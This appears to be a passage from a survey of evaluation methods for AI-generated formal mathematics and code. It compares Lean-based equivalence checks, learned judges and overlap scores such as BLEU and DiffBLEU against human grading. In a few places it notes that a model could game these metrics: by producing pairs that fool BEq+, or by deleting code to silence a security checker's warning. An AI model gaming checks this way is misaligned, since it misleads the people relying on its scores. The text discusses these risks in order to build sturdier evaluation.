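A stricter check uses Lean to try to prove that the model's statement and the reference imply each other. The BEq method does this with a limited set of proof commands, some of them chosen by a language model. In BEq+, Poiroux and colleagues replaced the language model with fixed strategies, and the method runs on an ordinary processor.

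To test whether the candidate implies the reference, BEq+ treats the candidate as a known theorem and tries to prove the reference from it:

1. It runs a search command to see whether the candidate proves the reference directly. This can succeed when only the variable names differ.
2. If that fails, it matches the two conclusions. It then tries to prove each of the candidate's conditions from the reference's conditions, using commands for logic and algebra.
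3. If the conclusions don't match, it derives the candidate's conclusion as an intermediate result and tries to reach the reference's conclusion from there.

BEq+ then swaps the two statements and repeats the process. It accepts the candidate only if both directions succeed.

If the candidate lists the conditions in another order and writes `10 * z = 7 * y`, BEq+ only has to swap the sides of an equation, which is easy in both directions. If the candidate leaves out `x ≠ 0`, it still implies the reference, because it has the same conclusion with fewer conditions. But to derive the candidate from the reference, Lean would have to prove that x is not 0, which doesn't follow from the candidate's conditions. If the candidate has `8 * y`, Lean would have to prove 2x = 5y from 2x = 8y, which is impossible when x is not 0.

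### How closely BEq+ follows human judgement

Poiroux and colleagues compared BEq+ with their own manual grading on ProofNet#, their corrected version of a set of 371 undergraduate exercises. For each of 65 results from different combinations of model and method, they calculated the share of statements that a person judged correct and the share that BEq+ accepted. These shares had a Pearson correlation of 0.974 and a Kendall correlation of 0.872, so BEq+ ranked about 94% of pairs of results in the same order as the manual grading, ignoring ties. The share that passed the type check had correlations of only 0.655 and 0.560 with the share judged correct.

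The table shows results for four of these models on the test half of the exercises. Each model wrote 50 translations of every exercise. The researchers discarded those that failed the type check and kept the one most similar to the others.

| Model | Passed the type check | Correct, judged by people | Accepted by BEq+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 45.1% | 23.4% |
| Llemma 7B | 88.6% | 29.3% | 17.9% |
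| Llemma 34B | 84.2% | 28.3% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% |

BEq+ ranks all four models correctly, while the type check puts GPT-4o below both Llemma models. But BEq+ accepts only about half as many of GPT-4o's statements as people do.

BEq+'s record on individual statements explains the gap. On 3,752 candidates that people had labelled, 98.0% of those it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 48.3% of the correct ones. The share of correct candidates it accepted fell from 62.5% when the reference had fewer than 115 characters to 29.6% when the reference had more than 165.

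The correlation of 0.974 therefore supports using BEq+ to rank models, but not to estimate how many statements are correct. The 65 results also come from only a few models that differ widely in ability, which raises the correlation, as in EnvTrace. A model that writes correct statements in an unusual form could still rank too low.

### When a proof of equivalence proves too much

BEq+ can also accept a wrong statement. In one of Poiroux and colleagues' examples, the reference statement is that if one ordinary whole number divides another among the Gaussian integers (complex numbers such as 2 + 3i whose two parts are whole numbers), it also divides it among the ordinary whole numbers. The model's version is only that if a divides b, then a divides b. Both statements are true and easy to prove, so Lean could prove each without relying on the other.

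Any two proved theorems imply each other in this sense. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean, because its library contains proofs of both. The real-number and rational-number versions of the ratio problem are equivalent for the same reason. Mutual implication therefore counts too many theorems as having the same meaning, and a stronger prover makes the problem worse. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs, it proved both directions for 43 to 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs under two of the four prompts they tried.

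SemantEq instead restricts how a proof can derive one statement from the other. A proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite an expression using an equation or equivalence from the library, change variables, or weaken a claim, such as by dropping part of it. A program searches for such a proof in each direction and audits any it finds. In one audit, the program removes the statement that the proof is supposed to start from and rejects the proof if it still works.

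Li and colleagues tested the program on 1,303 of the labelled pairs:

| Labels | Method | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SemantEq | 242 of 471 | 0 of 832 |
| Original | BEq+ | 230 of 471 | 8 of 832 |
| Revised | SemantEq | 242 of 369 | 0 of 934 |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 of 369 | 10 of 934 |

Li and colleagues revised the labels in their own review, which changed 102 candidates from correct to wrong. They chose 88 of these for review partly because SemantEq's programs had failed to accept them. People made the final decisions, but choosing cases this way can only help SemantEq, so the original labels give a fairer comparison. On the original labels, SemantEq accepts slightly more correct candidates than BEq+ and avoids BEq+'s few mistakes.

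The difference is much larger on pairs chosen to be difficult. Li and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs, half of them specially constructed. BEq+ accepted 54 as equivalent, including all 18 in which the researchers had added an extra claim to a real statement. SemantEq accepted none. These pairs can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur in practice, but a model trained to score well on BEq+ could learn to produce them.

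The audit also makes it safer to use a language model as the prover. With the best of the four prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's audited proofs confirmed 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for SemantEq's own search and 245 for BEq+. The audit rejected all 104 non-equivalent pairs.

### Testing a theorem by its consequences

*ShadowBench* splits the reference into smaller theorems called shadows. If the reference says that A implies both B and C, the shadows could be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A language model drafts the shadows, and Lean confirms that together they are equivalent to the reference. A candidate passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply the candidate. A candidate that is missing a conclusion fails the first requirement, and one with an extra conclusion fails the second.

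The benchmark has 178 problems at postgraduate or research level, and systems must translate both the theorem and its proof. Six systems produced 242 answers that compiled, and two mathematicians who judged these answers found that only 43 stated the right theorem. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
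| Compiles | 43 of 43 | 199 of 199 |
| BLEU above 0.1 | 29 of 43 | 95 of 199 |
| Majority vote of language-model judges | 4 of 43 | 13 of 199 |
| BEq+ | 8 of 43 | 12 of 199 |
| Shadow checks | 40 of 43 | 0 of 199 |

In Han and colleagues' summary of these results, BLEU agreed with the experts 55.0% of the time, BEq+ 80.6% and the shadow checks 98.8%. Rejecting every answer would have agreed with the experts 82.2% of the time, slightly more often than BEq+.

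BEq+ does worse here than on the undergraduate exercises, partly because it compares only the final theorem. Answers to these problems often include definitions of their own, which can change what the theorem means. The shadow checks have a related weakness, and missed three correct answers that named their definitions differently from the reference. Like BEq+, the shadow checks could also accept an unrelated true theorem, but they didn't do so for any of these 199 wrong answers.

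BLEU ranked the six systems better than BEq+ did. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.90, compared with 0.76 for BEq+ and 1.00 for the shadow checks. However, this is an easy test, since two systems produced 37 of the 43 correct answers. Even the compile rate, which accepts every wrong answer in the table, reached a correlation of 0.99.

The best system that Han and colleagues tested, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, produced output that compiled on 61.8% of the problems but passed the shadow checks on only 11.2%. Stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are better evidence of the gap between the two measures than of what AI can do now.

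### Judging a statement without a reference

BEq+, SemantEq and the shadow checks all need a correct formal statement to start from. When none exists, a model can compare the candidate with the original wording instead. Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this and tested it on 80 statements, roughly half of which were correct translations. Its accuracy was 65%, compared with 47.5% for GPT-4o and an average of 80% for human experts. The experts' error rate suggests that mistranslations are hard to spot even for people who know Lean.

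Lu and colleagues made the wrong statements in their test sets with simple rules, such as changing a constant or an exponent. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on errors of this kind, it caught only 5% of the wrong statements in their test. For *FormalRx*, Wang and colleagues sorted errors into 28 types, including confused quantifiers ("for all" instead of "there exists"), missing conditions and Lean's unusual subtraction. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether a statement is correct, classify and locate any error, and correct the statement.

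On 7,030 test statements, the model's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.88, which combines the share of wrong statements it flagged with the share of flagged statements that were wrong. This is only slightly better than calling every statement wrong, which would score about 0.85 because about three-quarters of the statements were wrong. The published figures imply that the model accepted 16% of wrong statements and rejected about 18% of correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no special training for the task, did almost as well, accepting 16% of wrong statements and rejecting 23% of correct ones.

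The model's advantage over Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in diagnosis, where it scored 0.71 for naming the type of error, compared with 0.48. The two were close on correction, at 73% and 71% of all test statements, including those that needed no correction. But the model's training data came from the same process as the test. On ConsistencyCheck, a separate collection of naturally occurring errors, its F1 for verdicts was 0.60, compared with 0.74 for GPT-5-mini.

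Wang and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.40 for BLEU, with correct statements as the positive class. At their cut-off, BLEU accepted about 97% of both correct and wrong statements, so it did not distinguish between them. However, the correct statements in this test seem to be the unaltered originals, which would have scored a perfect 1 against a formal reference. BLEU must therefore have compared the candidates with something else, presumably the ordinary-language text. This result doesn't show how BLEU performs with a formal reference and shouldn't be pooled with the scores from *FormalAlign*.

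### How proofs of equivalence compare with tests

Proving that the candidate and the reference imply each other shows that they are logically equivalent, whereas a program can pass its unit tests and still be wrong. If Lean fails to find a proof, however, the two statements may still be equivalent. Weak proof searches therefore make scores too low, while weak tests make them too high.

More computing time doesn't necessarily help. When Li and colleagues gave SemantEq's search almost nine times as much time, it accepted at most three more of the 407 equivalent pairs, because the pairs it still missed needed kinds of steps that the search couldn't take. No method could find every proof of equivalence, for much the same reason that no checker can compare all programs.

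A counterexample can settle a question that a failed proof search leaves open. For the version of the ratio problem with `8 * y`, the values x = 4, y = 1 and z = 0.7 satisfy all the conditions, but z/x is 0.175 instead of 0.28. As with a unit test, one failing case is enough to show that the statement is false. This method can't detect a true statement that doesn't match the intended problem.

Neither kind of check helps if the reference is wrong. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference statements (32%) in the Lean 4 version of ProofNet. A correct translation of one of those exercises would fail an equivalence check, while one that reproduced the mistake would pass.

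The researchers read every reference several times, searched for counterexamples and contradictory conditions, and used a theorem-proving model to look for proofs that exploited a flaw in the statement. If an exercise that should be hard has a one-line proof, its formal statement probably doesn't match what its author meant.

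## Near misses and the remaining uses of overlap scores

The best argument for overlap scores is that they can show how close a failed answer came to being correct. For example, the function `def is_adult(age): return age > 18` is wrong only because it's missing an `=` after the `>`. Pass@1 gives it zero, the same as an empty answer, but a programmer who notices the mistake can fix it in seconds and may prefer that to writing the function from scratch.

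Evtikhiev and Sokolov give the example of a request to remove the `None` values from a Python dictionary. One answer, `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))`, has one closing bracket too many. With that bracket removed, it would still wrongly drop zeros and empty strings. Another answer, `list(d.values())`, lists every value. Both fail, but the first is much easier to turn into a solution. The share of tests passed also gives partial credit, but it depends on how many cases fail, not on how much code a programmer has to change.

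### What programmers found useful

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 professional programmers to rate five models' answers to HumanEval problems. All five models are now long out of date. The programmers compared each answer with the reference solution, then rated how useful the answer would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to correct. The final data covered 290 answers.

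Of the 213 answers that failed the tests, the programmers rated 90 (42%) as at least somewhat useful. They rated only 2 of the 77 passing answers below that level. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.62 with passing the tests, 0.48 with edit similarity and 0.36 with BLEU. Edit similarity is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the answer into the reference, divided by the length of the longer text and then subtracted from 1.

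Dibia and colleagues then combined tests and similarity:

Combined score = min(1, Pass + edit similarity)

Pass is 1 if the answer passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The combined score gives a working answer full marks however it is written, and scores a failing answer by its edit similarity. It correlated with perceived usefulness at 0.70, higher than either part alone.

Edit similarity is a poor measure of correctness. The faulty age function gets 0.97 because it differs from the 35-character reference by one character. Suppose model A solves 60% of problems and its failures have an average edit similarity of 0.3, while model B solves 45% and its failures average 0.6. If each solved problem counts as 1, A's combined score is 0.72 and B's is 0.78. B may be the better choice for a programmer who edits every suggestion, but not for someone who needs code that works.

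The 42% figure is probably too high for ordinary use of these models. Dibia and colleagues wanted to study cases where tests and similarity disagreed, so they drew about two-thirds of the problems from such cases, although these made up only 30% of the largest model's answers. Their sample therefore over-represents failing answers that closely resemble the reference.

The programmers could also see the correct solution, which makes a fault easier to spot, and they estimated the effort of a repair without doing it. In real work, someone may not notice that `>` should be `>=`. A near miss like that can do more harm than an obviously useless answer.

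Even perceived effort correlated less strongly with edit similarity (0.48) than with test results (0.62). This makes sense because the effort depends on how far the code is from the nearest working program, which may look nothing like the reference. For example, a correct answer in an unusual style needs no repair but may have low edit similarity.

### How large a difference has to be

Evtikhiev and Sokolov compared six scores with human grades from 0 to 4. A near miss could earn a 3, which means the code is helpful but needs a slight change. They used two sets of Python tasks: CoNaLa, which consists mostly of one-line answers to Stack Overflow questions, and the Hearthstone trading cards.

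"Out of the BLEU" had only five real models for CoNaLa and two for Hearthstone, so it added variants made by replacing 1 to 30% of a model's answers with better or worse ones. To compare two models, it redrew the test problems at random 1,000 times and counted a difference as significant if it had at least 95% confidence.

The table shows how often graders disagreed with a significant difference in score, either finding no significant difference or preferring the lower-scoring model. ChrF compares runs of characters, and RUBY compares the programs' structure where it can.

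| Score | CoNaLa, gap of 2–5 points | CoNaLa, 5–10 | CoNaLa, 10 or more | Hearthstone, 2–4 | Hearthstone, 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 24.4% | 27.3% |
| CodeBLEU | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | no pairs |
| ROUGE-L | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 0% | no pairs |
| METEOR | 14.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 18.9% | 22.9% |
| ChrF | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RUBY | 21.0% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.0% | no pairs |

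Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommend a gap of at least five points on CoNaLa and two on Hearthstone before claiming that one model is better. That advice suits ROUGE-L and ChrF, but BLEU's error rate exceeds 5% even at larger gaps. On Hearthstone, the two real models were 5.3 BLEU points apart, yet the graders couldn't reliably tell which was better. Many of the large gaps between variants probably come from the difference between these two models, which would explain why BLEU was no more reliable at wider gaps.

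Models with nearly equal BLEU scores can also differ in quality. On CoNaLa, Codex and an older model called TranX had almost the same BLEU (33.0 and 33.1), but human grades, converted to a 100-point scale, were 59.9 for Codex and 40.1 for TranX. Of all the model pairs that BLEU couldn't distinguish, 85.5% differed significantly in their human grades.

These thresholds don't transfer to other benchmarks. They differ between the two datasets in this one study, and all the variants come from a few old models.

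### Near misses from coding agents

Both studies used models that wrote one short answer and stopped. An agent that runs its own code can see an error message and add a missing bracket before anyone reads the program. The remaining faults are more likely to be ones its tests didn't reveal, and a person may also find those hard to spot. So high similarity to the reference is less reassuring than it was for the programmers in 2022.

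An agent's failed work may still be useful, but neither study measured this. An evaluator could measure it directly by recording how much time, computation or human editing it takes to turn the failed version into one that passes.

The finding that effort matters probably does apply to agents, because people have to review the agents' changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measures how much code models alter when they repair a bug, and compares models on repairs that work. In two of its examples, o4-mini made the smaller change but renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU rated GPT-4.1's edit as smaller because it left long runs of tokens intact, whereas o4-mini's renaming broke them up. The paper therefore uses token edit distance as its main measure.

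### Scoring only the changed text

Overlap scores are especially misleading for edits, because most of the text should stay the same. In FixEval, a script that returned the faulty program unchanged had the highest BLEU. The survey *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) describes the same problem in code review, where one earlier study reported median CodeBLEU scores above 80%. A model that makes a small change in the wrong place can still score that high.

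DiffBLEU leaves out the unchanged text. It uses a diff, a list of the lines that an edit removes and adds:

DiffBLEU = BLEU(diff from original to answer, diff from original to reference)

*CodePlan* (2023) used this score to evaluate changes across whole software projects. Suppose a 300-token file contains the line `return age > 18`, and the correct edit changes `>` to `>=`. The reference diff consists of `- return age > 18` and `+ return age >= 18`, which is ten tokens, counting the minus and plus signs.

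| What the model does | BLEU, whole file | DiffBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the file unchanged | 0.99 | 0 |
| Changes `>` to `<` | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Changes `>` to `>=` | 1 | 1 |

DiffBLEU correctly gives the unchanged file zero, but it gives 0.78 to an edit that makes the function worse, because it and the reference edit remove the same line. Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Excision Score* because matching deletions can outweigh differences in the replacement text. DiffBLEU can also match a word that one edit adds with a word that the other removes.

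Excision Score first removes the tokens that the original, the answer and the reference share, then scores added, kept and deleted n-grams separately. Its developers tested it on HumanEvalFix, a set of 984 short programs with planted bugs in six languages. Nine models each tried every repair three times, and 45% of the 26,568 results passed the tests.

For single answers, BLEU's correlation with passing was about 0.51 and Excision Score's was 0.64. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen working repair would score higher than a randomly chosen failed one about 80% of the time on BLEU and 88% on Excision Score. BLEU did much better here than on most other code tasks, probably because a repair has to keep most of the program, which leaves less room for differences in style. DiffBLEU did worse than Excision Score. It compares whole lines, while many of these bugs affect only a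 few tokens in a line.

Gruzinov and colleagues also added the same 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the start of the original, the answer and the reference. This didn't affect whether the repairs worked, but BLEU's correlation with passing fell from about 0.51 to 0.45. DiffBLEU and Excision Score didn't change, which is direct evidence that removing shared text helps.

The benefit depends on the size of the edit. On CanItEdit, where the reference edits change about 21% of the code instead of 5%, the differences between the scores were not significant.

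### Why 0.978 across models isn't enough

In *NoFunEval*, Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) report a much higher correlation, 0.978, between DiffBLEU scores and accuracy for 27 models on HumanEvalFix. They conclude that DiffBLEU is a reliable and lighter alternative to running the code.

A high correlation with accuracy across models doesn't validate DiffBLEU for single answers. A score that ignored the code and gave every answer its model's overall pass rate would have a correlation of exactly 1 with accuracy across models. But it couldn't show which of a model's answers work, because they would all get the same score.

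DiffBLEU does take the code into account, but in the Excision Score experiment even the best score reached only 0.64 for single answers to HumanEvalFix. The two experiments used different models and languages, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a difference in what they measure could easily produce a gap this large.

As in EnvTrace, very weak models may have raised the correlation. Accuracy ranged from 7.7% for StarCoder-1B to 90.2% for GPT-4, so the correlation is little evidence of whether DiffBLEU could distinguish DeepSeekCoder-33B-Inst (81.0%) from Llama-3-70B-Inst (81.7%).

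Singhal and colleagues used DiffBLEU to score 98 edits meant to make Android apps respond faster or use less memory, energy or bandwidth, because testing them would have required many different devices and set-ups. GPT-4's best score for response time was 35.9 out of 100, but a low score could mean either a bad edit or a good optimisation that the original developer hadn't chosen. We can't tell which from the correlation on HumanEvalFix, because most bugs in that benchmark have an obvious small fix. On security flaws, which people can often fix in several ways, DiffBLEU's average correlation with an automatic code checker was only 0.72.

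For security and maintainability, the researchers multiplied the checker's result by DiffBLEU. The checker confirms that a warning has gone, but a model can remove the warning by deleting the code that caused it. The combined score gives little credit for such a deletion if the reference makes a different change. This is a sensible use of an overlap score, though it also penalises valid fixes that differ from the reference.

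### BLEU as a training reward

In *BLEUBERI* (2025), Chang, Kim and colleagues used BLEU to train models to follow instructions. A model writes several answers to a prompt, and the training makes those with above-average BLEU more likely. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average on four chat benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer, raised it to 45.9.

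BLEU also matched people's choices between two chatbot answers 74.2% of the time when it used five reference answers from strong language models. Always choosing the longer answer matched their choices 65.1% of the time. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's match rate fell to 60.9%. So BLEU can provide useful information about the quality of a chat answer, at least when the references are good.

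The results are much weaker evidence about code and maths, because most of the training prompts involved writing and none of the four benchmarks measures whether programs pass unit tests. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed well with reward models on code, but a reward model can also give a high score to code that only looks right. Agreement was poor on maths and reasoning, which they attribute partly to equivalent expressions that look different.

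The even-numbers task shows how using BLEU as a reward could reinforce a mistake. Suppose the model writes two answers, the line with the wrong digit (BLEU 0.87) and the correct `filter` version (0.22). Training that compares each score with their average, 0.545, would make the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. A reward based on unit tests would do the opposite.

### ROUGE-L over many kinds of task

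*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) used ROUGE-L to evaluate models on 119 English tasks that they hadn't trained on. The researchers wanted a single score because the tasks varied so much. They also asked people how often a model's answer was at least as good as the reference, and these ratings correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.998 across several methods.

That supports using ROUGE-L to summarise performance across this mixture, but not to judge each task in it. If every task counts equally, raising the score on one task from 20 to 90 adds only 0.6 points to the average. ROUGE-L could therefore badly mismeasure performance on a code or maths task without much effect on the overall correlation. The paper also warns that copying the input can score well on tasks such as correcting errors.

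How well ROUGE-L detects wrong answers also depends on the form of the answer. If a maths task asks only for a number, ROUGE-L works like a strict final-answer check, because the number either matches the reference or doesn't. If the task also asks for the working, an answer with the wrong number can still score well because its other words match the reference. An average over both kinds of task doesn't show how much each kind contributed to the score.

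### Current practice

Recent papers mostly judge code by running it and use overlap scores, if at all, as a supplement. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* compares its models by pass@1. *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (2025) runs tests to determine whether a patch works, and also measures how close the patch is to the human one, mainly to learn more about the patches that fail.

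*CodeForge-MA* uses the share of tests passed as the model's reward and tracks CodeBLEU during training. The paper compares the full method with seven versions that each lack one component, and CodeBLEU ranks all eight in the same order as pass@1. This gives some support for using CodeBLEU to compare versions of one model, as in *Delulu*. But these are final results, so they don't show whether CodeBLEU gives an early or reliable warning of problems during training.

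### How to report an overlap score

A paper that reports an overlap score for code or maths should also report a correctness result for the same answers, and describe the overlap score as a measure of closeness to a reference. Closeness is most useful for answers that failed because, as Dibia and colleagues point out, a working program doesn't become more correct by looking more like the reference. It therefore helps to report the overlap scores for failed answers separately.

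To test whether a model's failures are easy to fix, evaluators should fix a sample of them and record the number of tokens changed and the time taken. These measurements are better evidence than BLEU, and they don't depend on the style of one reference solution.

For edits, the score should cover only the changed text, and papers should include the unchanged original as a baseline. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* also recommends measuring whether the model has moved the code closer to the reference. It favours standard BLEU software because researchers can reproduce the results. It found 48 combinations of task and metric, 22 of which appeared in only one paper.

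Two models' scores are comparable only if the problems, references and settings are the same. In PROBE, for example, similarity fell steeply on problems with longer and more complex reference solutions. Researchers should test whether a difference is significant by resampling the problems, as Evtikhiev and Sokolov did, instead of relying on a fixed gap of two or five points. Even a significant difference shows only that one model's answers are closer to the references. To claim that the model is better, researchers need evidence that the score ranks similar models correctly on similar tasks.

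When nobody can run the code, an overlap score is sometimes the only automatic measure available. People who know the task should then inspect a sample of low-scoring and high-scoring answers, and report how many of the low-scoring ones were valid alternatives and how many of the high-scoring ones were wrong. This check is less important when the question is about the text itself, such as whether a model has copied a published solution.
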